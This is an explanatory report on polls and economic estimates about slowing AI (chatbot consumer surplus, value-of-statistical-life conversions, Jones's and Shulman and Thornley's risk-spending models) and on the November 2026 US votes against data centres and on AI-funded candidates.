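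A split of about 60 to 40 is still much closer than the 80 to 20 in the Fox News polls. Some of the difference comes from the mix of countries, since the preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. The balanced introductions probably also reminded people how innovation could benefit them. The main analysis also included respondents who failed a test of whether they were reading the questions. Anyone who clicks at random chooses safety half the time, which pulls the result towards an even split.

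The preference was weaker in Brazil and South Africa and weaker still in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). If Chinese respondents as a whole had no preference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance in about 7 per cent of such samples. That is above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the experiment does not establish a preference in China, though it does not rule one out. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

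Support for international rules matters for the question about falling behind China, because Americans would give up less by slowing AI if China slowed down too. Americans in the experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. In the May Fox News poll, 51 per cent of American voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted to act independently. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies and offered a "not sure" option, and found 55 per cent in favour and 26 per cent against. Public support for an agreement with China would be harder to win than support for the coordination described in either poll.

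### Why the experiment does not set a price

Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between proposals with different purposes, without telling them how much safer a safety proposal would make them or how much innovation it would prevent. A person could strongly prefer safety and still refuse to give up a single useful product for it. Respondents were also comparing kinds of regulation. Many people think of regulation as a way to prevent harm and expect companies to innovate without it, so someone who values innovation highly might still choose a safety proposal. Even proposals to strengthen innovation scored above the midpoint on a separate scale from 1 to 7, so people generally liked both kinds.

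A conjoint experiment can estimate what people would pay for a feature of a proposal if the proposals also differ in cost. Suppose every extra $10 a month made people 5 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, and aiming at safety instead of innovation made them 12 points more likely to choose it. The safety aim would then be worth about $24 a month to them (12 ÷ 5 × $10). Without a cost feature, the experiment can show that safety matters more to people than who writes the rules, but not how much they would pay for it.

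As the pollsters describe them, the Gallup, Axios, Fox News and Change Research questions don't quantify what people would give up either. None includes a sum of money, a particular medical treatment that would arrive late or a numerical chance of catastrophe. Delayed medicine would probably be the hardest sacrifice to accept. Medicine was the most popular reason for developing expert-level AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the only one of seven areas in Annenberg's where most people, 57 per cent, expected AI to do good. Axios's respondents accepted a delay to "breakthroughs", but a person with a sick parent might answer differently if the breakthrough were a cancer drug and the delay two years.

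A pollster could test this as AP-NORC tested climate charges, by randomly assigning respondents to be told that a pause would delay new treatments by six months, two years or ten years. A large fall in support as the delay grew would suggest people were weighing the delay, while little change would suggest they were expressing a general attitude to AI. Respondents would also need to know how far the pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe to judge whether it was worth it, and no pollster could give them a reliable figure.

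## What AI chatbots are worth to users, and how much risk that would justify

Economists have estimated how much money existing chatbots are worth to their users, whereas polls on slowing AI don't put a monetary value on what people would give up. Analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert small risks of death into money. Dividing a chatbot's worth to a user by the VSL gives the risk of death that would cancel out the benefit, which is very small for most users.

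### A month without chatbots

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for money. Each user saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The sample matched the country's adults in age, gender and ethnicity but excluded people who had never used such tools.

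The economists used the answers to estimate what share of users would turn down each amount. Half would turn down about $11, so that is the median willingness to accept (WTA). The average was $124.50. Collis presented results from an earlier survey that help explain why the average is so much higher than the median.

| Offer for one month without AI tools | Share of users who would give up the tools |
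|---|---|
| $1 | 44% |
| $3 | 49% |
| $7 | 54% |
| $20 | 58% |
| $55 | 72% |
| $150 | 73% |
| $400 | 88% |

About 44 per cent of these users would have given up the tools for $1, while more than a quarter would have turned down $150. The median user placed little value on them, but a minority valued them so highly that they raised the average far above the median. In the 2026 survey, how often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it.

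The average also depends on the highest offer, which was $500. In March 2026, 12 per cent of users refused that offer, and the economists counted each of them at $500. These users account for roughly half of the $124.50 average (0.12 × $500 = $60). If they had all wanted $1,000, counting the full amount would have raised the average by about $60.

The offers were hypothetical, so some users may have exaggerated, and others who said they would accept $10 might regret it after a week without the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the trend more reliable than the amount in any one survey. In July 2025 the average was $98 and the median about $3.

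Multiplying the average by 12 months and by 115 million users, or 56 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64, gives a national consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies only an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that updates the estimate, put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. More people were using the tools by then, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

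### The risk that would cancel the benefit

At a VSL of $10 million, the value of chatbots converts into a risk of death as follows.

| Step | At the median | At the average |
|---|---|---|
| Value per month | $11.40 | $124.50 |
| Value per year (× 12) | $137 | $1,494 |
| Yearly risk of death worth the same (÷ $10 million) | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 6,700 |

Suppose chatbots carried a risk of death that users could escape only by giving them up. A user with the median valuation would be better off without them if the yearly risk were above 1 in 73,000. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a figure of about 41,000 American road deaths a year, or about 1 in 8,000 people. The average valuation would justify a risk slightly higher than that, and the median valuation a risk about a ninth as high as that of the roads. At the US Department of Transportation's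 higher VSL of $14.2 million, the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 104,000 for the median valuation and 1 in 9,500 for the average.

These figures also cover only the risk to users, but a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot. The whole surplus of $172 billion equals the value of preventing about 17,200 deaths, or a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 19,000 for each of 330 million Americans.

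The conversion is a poor measure of what people would lose in a slowdown, because they could keep the chatbots they have and would miss only the improvements. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average valuation rose by $26.50 a month, or $318 a year. Even if better models caused all of that rise, it would justify a yearly risk of only about 1 in 31,000.

Future benefits could be much larger. If AI led to medicines that cut everyone's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, this alone would be worth $10,000 a year to each person, nearly seven times the average value of the chatbots. The survey could not capture this benefit, since someone who gives up AI tools for a month can still take a drug that AI helped to discover. It also omits higher incomes from faster economic growth, for the same reason.

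The survey also misses most harms. A fifth of the users thought automation or other new technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, but giving up chatbots for a month would not protect that job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they also leave out other side effects, such as addiction and loss of expertise.

### Why using a chatbot does not mean accepting the risk

Suppose AI exposed everyone to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. Removing that risk would be worth $10,000 a year to each person, far more than chatbots are worth to the average user. But if the 115 million users contributed equally to the risk, a user who quit would reduce their own risk by an amount worth less than a hundredth of a cent a year. Like the residents of the hypothetical town with a dangerous product, users could sensibly keep using chatbots while voting for a rule to remove the danger.

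In practice, quitting might achieve even less, because three-quarters of the users in the survey had no paid subscription and companies also develop new models for business customers. Shulman and Thornley describe the same difficulty for anyone who works to prevent catastrophes.

The survey also asked users only about giving up AI on their own. An office worker may want a chatbot partly because colleagues have one. In the TikTok experiment, students wanted to be paid to leave the platform on their own, but many would have paid for everyone to leave together. If some chatbot users feel the same way, the $172 billion figure overstates what they would lose under a rule that applied to everyone.

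### What removing a 1 per cent risk would be worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the danger instead of the benefit. He assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade or two. This is lower than the typical answer of 5 or 10 per cent in a survey of AI researchers that he cites. (Shulman and Thornley warn that small changes in wording had a large effect on researchers' answers in an earlier survey.)

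At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. The payment could be spread over ten years at $10,000 a year, which is about seven times the average yearly value of the chatbots to users and 73 times the median.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. In 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, largely by cutting back on activities that could spread the virus. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 per cent was not necessarily the right amount. The incentives also differ, because people could immediately lower their own risk from the virus by staying at home, but they cannot do the same with AI by avoiding it.

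How much a country should spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main case, half of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He calculates the share of GDP that a purely selfish population should spend each year until the danger has passed.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case: 1% risk, ten years away | 15.8% |
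| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero if the total risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if spending is five times less effective than in the main case. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In 65 per cent of them the best amount was at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and in 33 per cent it was zero.

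Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so Jones treated every level of effectiveness, from useless to almost complete, as equally likely. The 65 per cent depends on that assumption, so it is not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile. Someone who expects the research to achieve little would give more weight to the simulations in which the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also assumed that companies will develop advanced AI, so his results do not directly show whether slowing them down would be worthwhile.

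### How much danger faster growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether society should use advanced AI if it would either make everyone much richer or kill everyone. In one version of his model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. He calculated the highest risk worth taking for that extra growth.

How much risk is justified depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a level of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit.

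| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

*Highest extinction risk worth accepting. Lifespans are unchanged in the first and last columns of results.*

At a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify only a 7.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, whereas extra years of life directly offset the chance of losing the years they have. Support for slowing AI could therefore depend heavily on whether people expect AI to bring better chatbots or much longer lives.

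In the model, poorer people should accept more danger than richer people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. This may help explain why, in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in India, Brazil and South Africa had a weaker preference for AI safety over innovation than people in Britain, Germany and the United States, though the countries differ in many other ways.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a similar model and reports much lower figures. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) With growth of 30 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction in this model is about 0.28 per cent at a risk aversion of 1.5, and 45 per cent at a risk aversion of 1.

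Much of their caution comes from the high value they put on life. At a risk aversion of 1.5, their formula implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones uses a ratio of six, based on official estimates of the value of a statistical life, so his ratio is closer to how people behave when they face ordinary dangers. That behaviour may be a poor guide to extinction risk, however.

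### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley's argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes does not assume that future generations matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

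They propose a package that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and would include vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They deliberately use a low value of a statistical life and a high discount rate.

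| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 of the world's population | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today of a benefit ten years away | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The package comfortably passes the test, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. But the 0.1-point reduction is the authors' judgement, and if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would cost more than it was worth.

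The argument is stronger for pandemics than for AI. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, which the world has experienced before. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, lowering its yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI safety would get up to $10 billion over the decade, and its benefit depends entirely on estimates of a danger that has never occurred.

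Shulman and Thornley believe voters would accept this kind of policy because it asks them to pay little more than their own safety is worth to them. They contrast it with policies that place extreme burdens on people alive today for the sake of future generations. They say those burdens could include very cautious regulation of technology, which could deprive people of new cures.

Evidence from other risks suggests that voters might not accept even the cheaper policy, which would cost each American about $120 a year, or $10 a month. In AP-NORC's 2025 poll, only 30 per cent supported a climate law that would cost their household that much. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness, even though each dollar spent saved about $15. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that politicians have little incentive to act, but hope that campaigners can draw more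 attention to the danger. Funding the policy from the general budget, as the Swiss did for their net-zero law, might also help.

### Objections to using the VSL

Estimates of the VSL usually come from changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000. The chatbot conversions are close to that range, and Shulman and Thornley's package would change each American's risk by about 5 in 10,000. Jones's 1 per cent risk is 100 times the usual change, and many people could not afford the $100,000 it implies they would pay to avoid it. His full model accounts for this by making each further dollar harder to give up. In the main case, ignoring this effect gives 40 per cent of GDP instead of 15.8 per cent. If people had to be paid to accept the risk, however, many might demand far more than $100,000.

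It also matters that everyone would share the risk. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay can expect his family to survive him. In his 2023 paper, Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for disagreeing, which is that people who die can leave children behind, but not if humanity goes extinct. People may therefore accept risks to their own lives that they would not accept for humanity. Surveys provide no reliable figure for how much more weight extinction should get, because moral judgements about it depend so heavily on the wording of the question.

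Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Workers can turn down a dangerous job if they think the pay is too low, but people who think a chatbot is too little compensation for a 1 per cent risk of death cannot escape that risk by cancelling their subscription.

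## The 2026 US elections: votes on data centres and AI candidates

People who cannot avoid a risk by cancelling a subscription can still vote. In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, dozens of communities voted on data centres. The AI industry and its critics also spent millions of dollars supporting or opposing candidates for Congress.

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures in 10 states for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. Voters chose to limit data centres, or declined to support them, in 40 of the 41. They had done the same in all six local votes earlier in the year. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a broader count of 47 measures and found the same single exception. In that count, the median share for the side that wanted restrictions was about 77 per cent.

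### What the measures would do

Seventeen of the 40 results were full or partial bans, three were six-month pauses in Maine, and nine were advisory votes. The rest concerned zoning, financial guarantees, particular projects or the right to hold a further vote.

None of the measures dealt with catastrophic risk. They did not cover how companies test AI systems, how powerful the systems may become or who is liable if one escapes human control. This is partly because city councils regulate land use, not software. An Ohio resident who feared human extinction from AI could vote against a data centre, but no local measure addressed the danger itself.

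The measures below varied. The Ohio results come from *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (The VW Independent, 2026), and the Wisconsin result comes from *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026). *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the exception, Harwood.

| Place | Question | Result |
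|---|---|---|
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centres in the city | About two-thirds in favour |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban data centres in the city | Nearly 77% in favour |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four pieces of land for data centres | About 80% against each |
| Perry, Ohio | Make data centres that get tax breaks guarantee the local tax revenue they promise | Over 87% in favour |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require a public vote on any plan worth over $450 million for a former car plant | 62.8% in favour |
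| Harwood, North Dakota | Require an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects | 75.6% against |

In Piqua, voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta. In Wilmington, residents voted to overrule the council even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. They may have wanted to stop the next developer or to punish the council.

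In Upper Sandusky, which has fewer than 7,000 people, a company had proposed a gas power plant that would sell electricity to a data centre next door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise the petition for a ban, was worried about farmland and local infrastructure that a new soybean plant was already straining. She told the Ohio Capital Journal that she did not oppose AI or development in general, but found the industry's methods "predatory". She thought there would have been less opposition if developers had not received tax breaks and residents had been given more say.

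Janesville's measure followed a failed plan for a data centre on the site of a closed General Motors plant. Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the measure, said many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns. Business groups replied that the site already needed $30 million of environmental cleanup and that a compulsory referendum would drive investors elsewhere. The measure would also apply to a large factory, which may be why it passed by a smaller margin than the bans.

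### The exception in North Dakota

Harwood, a city of about 940 people, voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of data centres and other large industrial projects. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there, although headlines described the result as a vote for data centres. The mayor, Blake Hankey, said its requirements would be a financial burden for such a small city.

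The campaign for the measure began as a protest against the data centre. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reported that the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign, said residents heard about the project only about three weeks before construction began, and he worried about noise near an elementary school. Applied Digital said it had held town halls and private meetings beyond what the law required. The measure's supporters blamed much of their defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

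Wording may also have mattered. Lundry found that support for restrictions averaged 76 per cent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 per cent in the nine measures that did not. But those nine include Harwood, and without it their average rises to about 69 per cent, which narrows the gap from 12 points to seven. Measures that did not name data centres also tended to be about something different, such as requiring a public vote on any large project.

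### Bills, water and being left out

Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters' worries about data centres included their demand for water and electricity, the land they cover, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the local grid. The benefits on offer were jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election" in which data centres were the part voters could see, and that people voted more about their bills than about the technology.

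Many campaigners were as angry about secrecy as about the buildings. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more openness about data centres, told Wisconsin Public Radio that voters were tired of learning about projects "way after the fact". The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, cited in Mansoor (2026), *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, lists energy bills, the environment and health as motives, along with anger at the power of technology companies. That anger is closer to a view about AI, though someone can resent a company's power without fearing that its software will kill anyone.

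These explanations come mostly from organisers, experts and reporters, so they don't show what share of voters had each motive. Organisers also have reason to emphasise water and noise, because a council can act on those complaints. Some voters who disliked AI itself may have made the same arguments.

One advisory vote, in Joliet, Illinois, did mention AI. Voters were asked whether the council should approve data centres to power artificial intelligence, and nearly 80 per cent said no, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). In four townships elsewhere in the state, where the question was about data centres in general, between 74 and 83 per cent voted no. If hostility to AI were the main motive, the no vote in Joliet would probably have been noticeably higher than in the townships. The comparison is rough, because the places differ and many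 voters already associate data centres with AI.

### Local costs and distant benefits

A data centre's neighbours hear its fans and share its grid, but most of the people who use its computers live elsewhere. Chatbots are worth an estimated $172 billion a year to their American users. If one data centre supplied 1 per cent of the AI that Americans use, its share would be $1.72 billion, or about $5 for each of 330 million people. A resident who blocked it would therefore lose about $5 a year if nobody built a replacement, and almost nothing if the company built it in the next county.

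A 50-cent increase in a monthly electricity bill would cost that resident more. Jobs and tax revenue could change the calculation, so developers emphasise them, but the value of AI to its users hardly affects it. The resident could therefore vote for a ban while using a chatbot every day and hoping that AI progresses quickly. Residents near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors in Japan were in a similar position, since much of the electricity went to Tokyo.

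The places that voted were not a random sample either. Many had a measure on the ballot because a project had already angered people enough to collect signatures. However, the results are close to national opinion. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports large majorities against.

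### Money in the races for Congress

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support safeguards.

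The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But advertisements from a group affiliated with Leading the Future attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts for immigration enforcement. The primary was a poor test of opinion on AI because several well-known candidates were running and the advertisements were not about AI.

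Most advertisements in the wider contest between the two sides did not discuss AI either. The industry's allies had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since most voters tell pollsters they prefer caution to speed. Groups that favoured regulation held the more popular position, but where their advertisements also left AI out, they presumably expected other issues to win more votes.

Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories in November, as Democrats won control of Congress. This does not prove that voters punished candidates for accepting the money, because a national swing towards one party defeats many well-funded candidates regardless of who funded them.

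The same caution applies to the races for governor. Democrats who promised moratoriums on new data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes all three as long Republican-controlled and as hot spots for data centre construction. But Democrats also gained hundreds of seats in state legislatures, and data centres were only one part of the three winners' platforms. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already ordered a halt to data centre permits in September. He evidently considered the issue politically dangerous, but his order also narrowed the difference between the parties on it.

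### How much AI mattered to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, regardless of which side they take. By mid-2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by salience, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

The exit polls seem to contradict this. In the NBC News poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took such answers to mean that data centres were a top issue for a majority. But only a ranking shows which issues come first. Voters can call any number of issues major, and someone who said so of 30 issues could still rank AI 29th. The poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as one afraid of losing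 control of AI.

Data centres probably did become a more prominent issue between the summer and the election, as campaigns gave them more attention. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) covers a survey for Climate Power, an advocacy group, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. That figure measures which party voters preferred on the issue, not how many votes the issue changed, and the group has an interest in persuading candidates to campaign on it.

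### National policy by December

The federal government had done much less than most Americans say they want. Its main agreement with the companies was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by the end of January. Congress was still discussing proposals for binding federal rules on the most advanced models. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and although the accord included some of the oversight they might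 want, it didn't make that oversight legally binding.

### Opposition to AI or to construction

The conditions that would have satisfied voters are the strongest evidence that these votes were about construction. The moratorium promised in Texas would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, none of which would make an AI system safer. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, opposition to a local data centre fell sharply when respondents were offered one with guardrails as the alternative. Perry's measure, which allowed data centres if they guaranteed the tax revenue they had promised, won by more than the bans in Piqua and Upper Sandusky. But people who wanted no data centre at all would also have voted for it, so the margin does not show how many would welcome one on those terms.

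Better terms do not always win approval for a data centre. DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project even though its developer had offered wider-ranging investments and protections than any before it, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). Some people may object to AI or its owners whatever they are offered. Residents may also have distrusted the promises, or valued a quiet village more than the money. People have opposed landfills and prisons for similar reasons.

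On the other reading, the measures gave people who want to restrain AI their only practical way to do it. Voters cannot stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training a model, but they can deny it a data centre. The exit polls are consistent with some people having voted for this reason, as are national surveys in which nearly two-thirds say AI is developing too fast. But many people who feel that way would probably have opposed a noisy, power-hungry building anyway, so the local results cannot show how many voted to slow AI.

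The industry's response could help show whether people oppose data centres because of local costs or because they dislike AI. The day after the election, a group of data centre companies pledged to operate openly and not to strain local power and water supplies. Rogelberg reported that OpenAI has begun to promote its sites by offering local benefits. If opposition fades where companies keep such promises, it was mostly about local costs. Dislike of AI becomes a more likely explanation if opposition persists even where bills stay flat and water is plentiful.

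The restrictions could slow AI whatever the voters intended. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before its 21 measures (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), and campaigners there want a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. The loss would be smaller than that, because some projects are already under construction and companies can move others to states or countries that want them.
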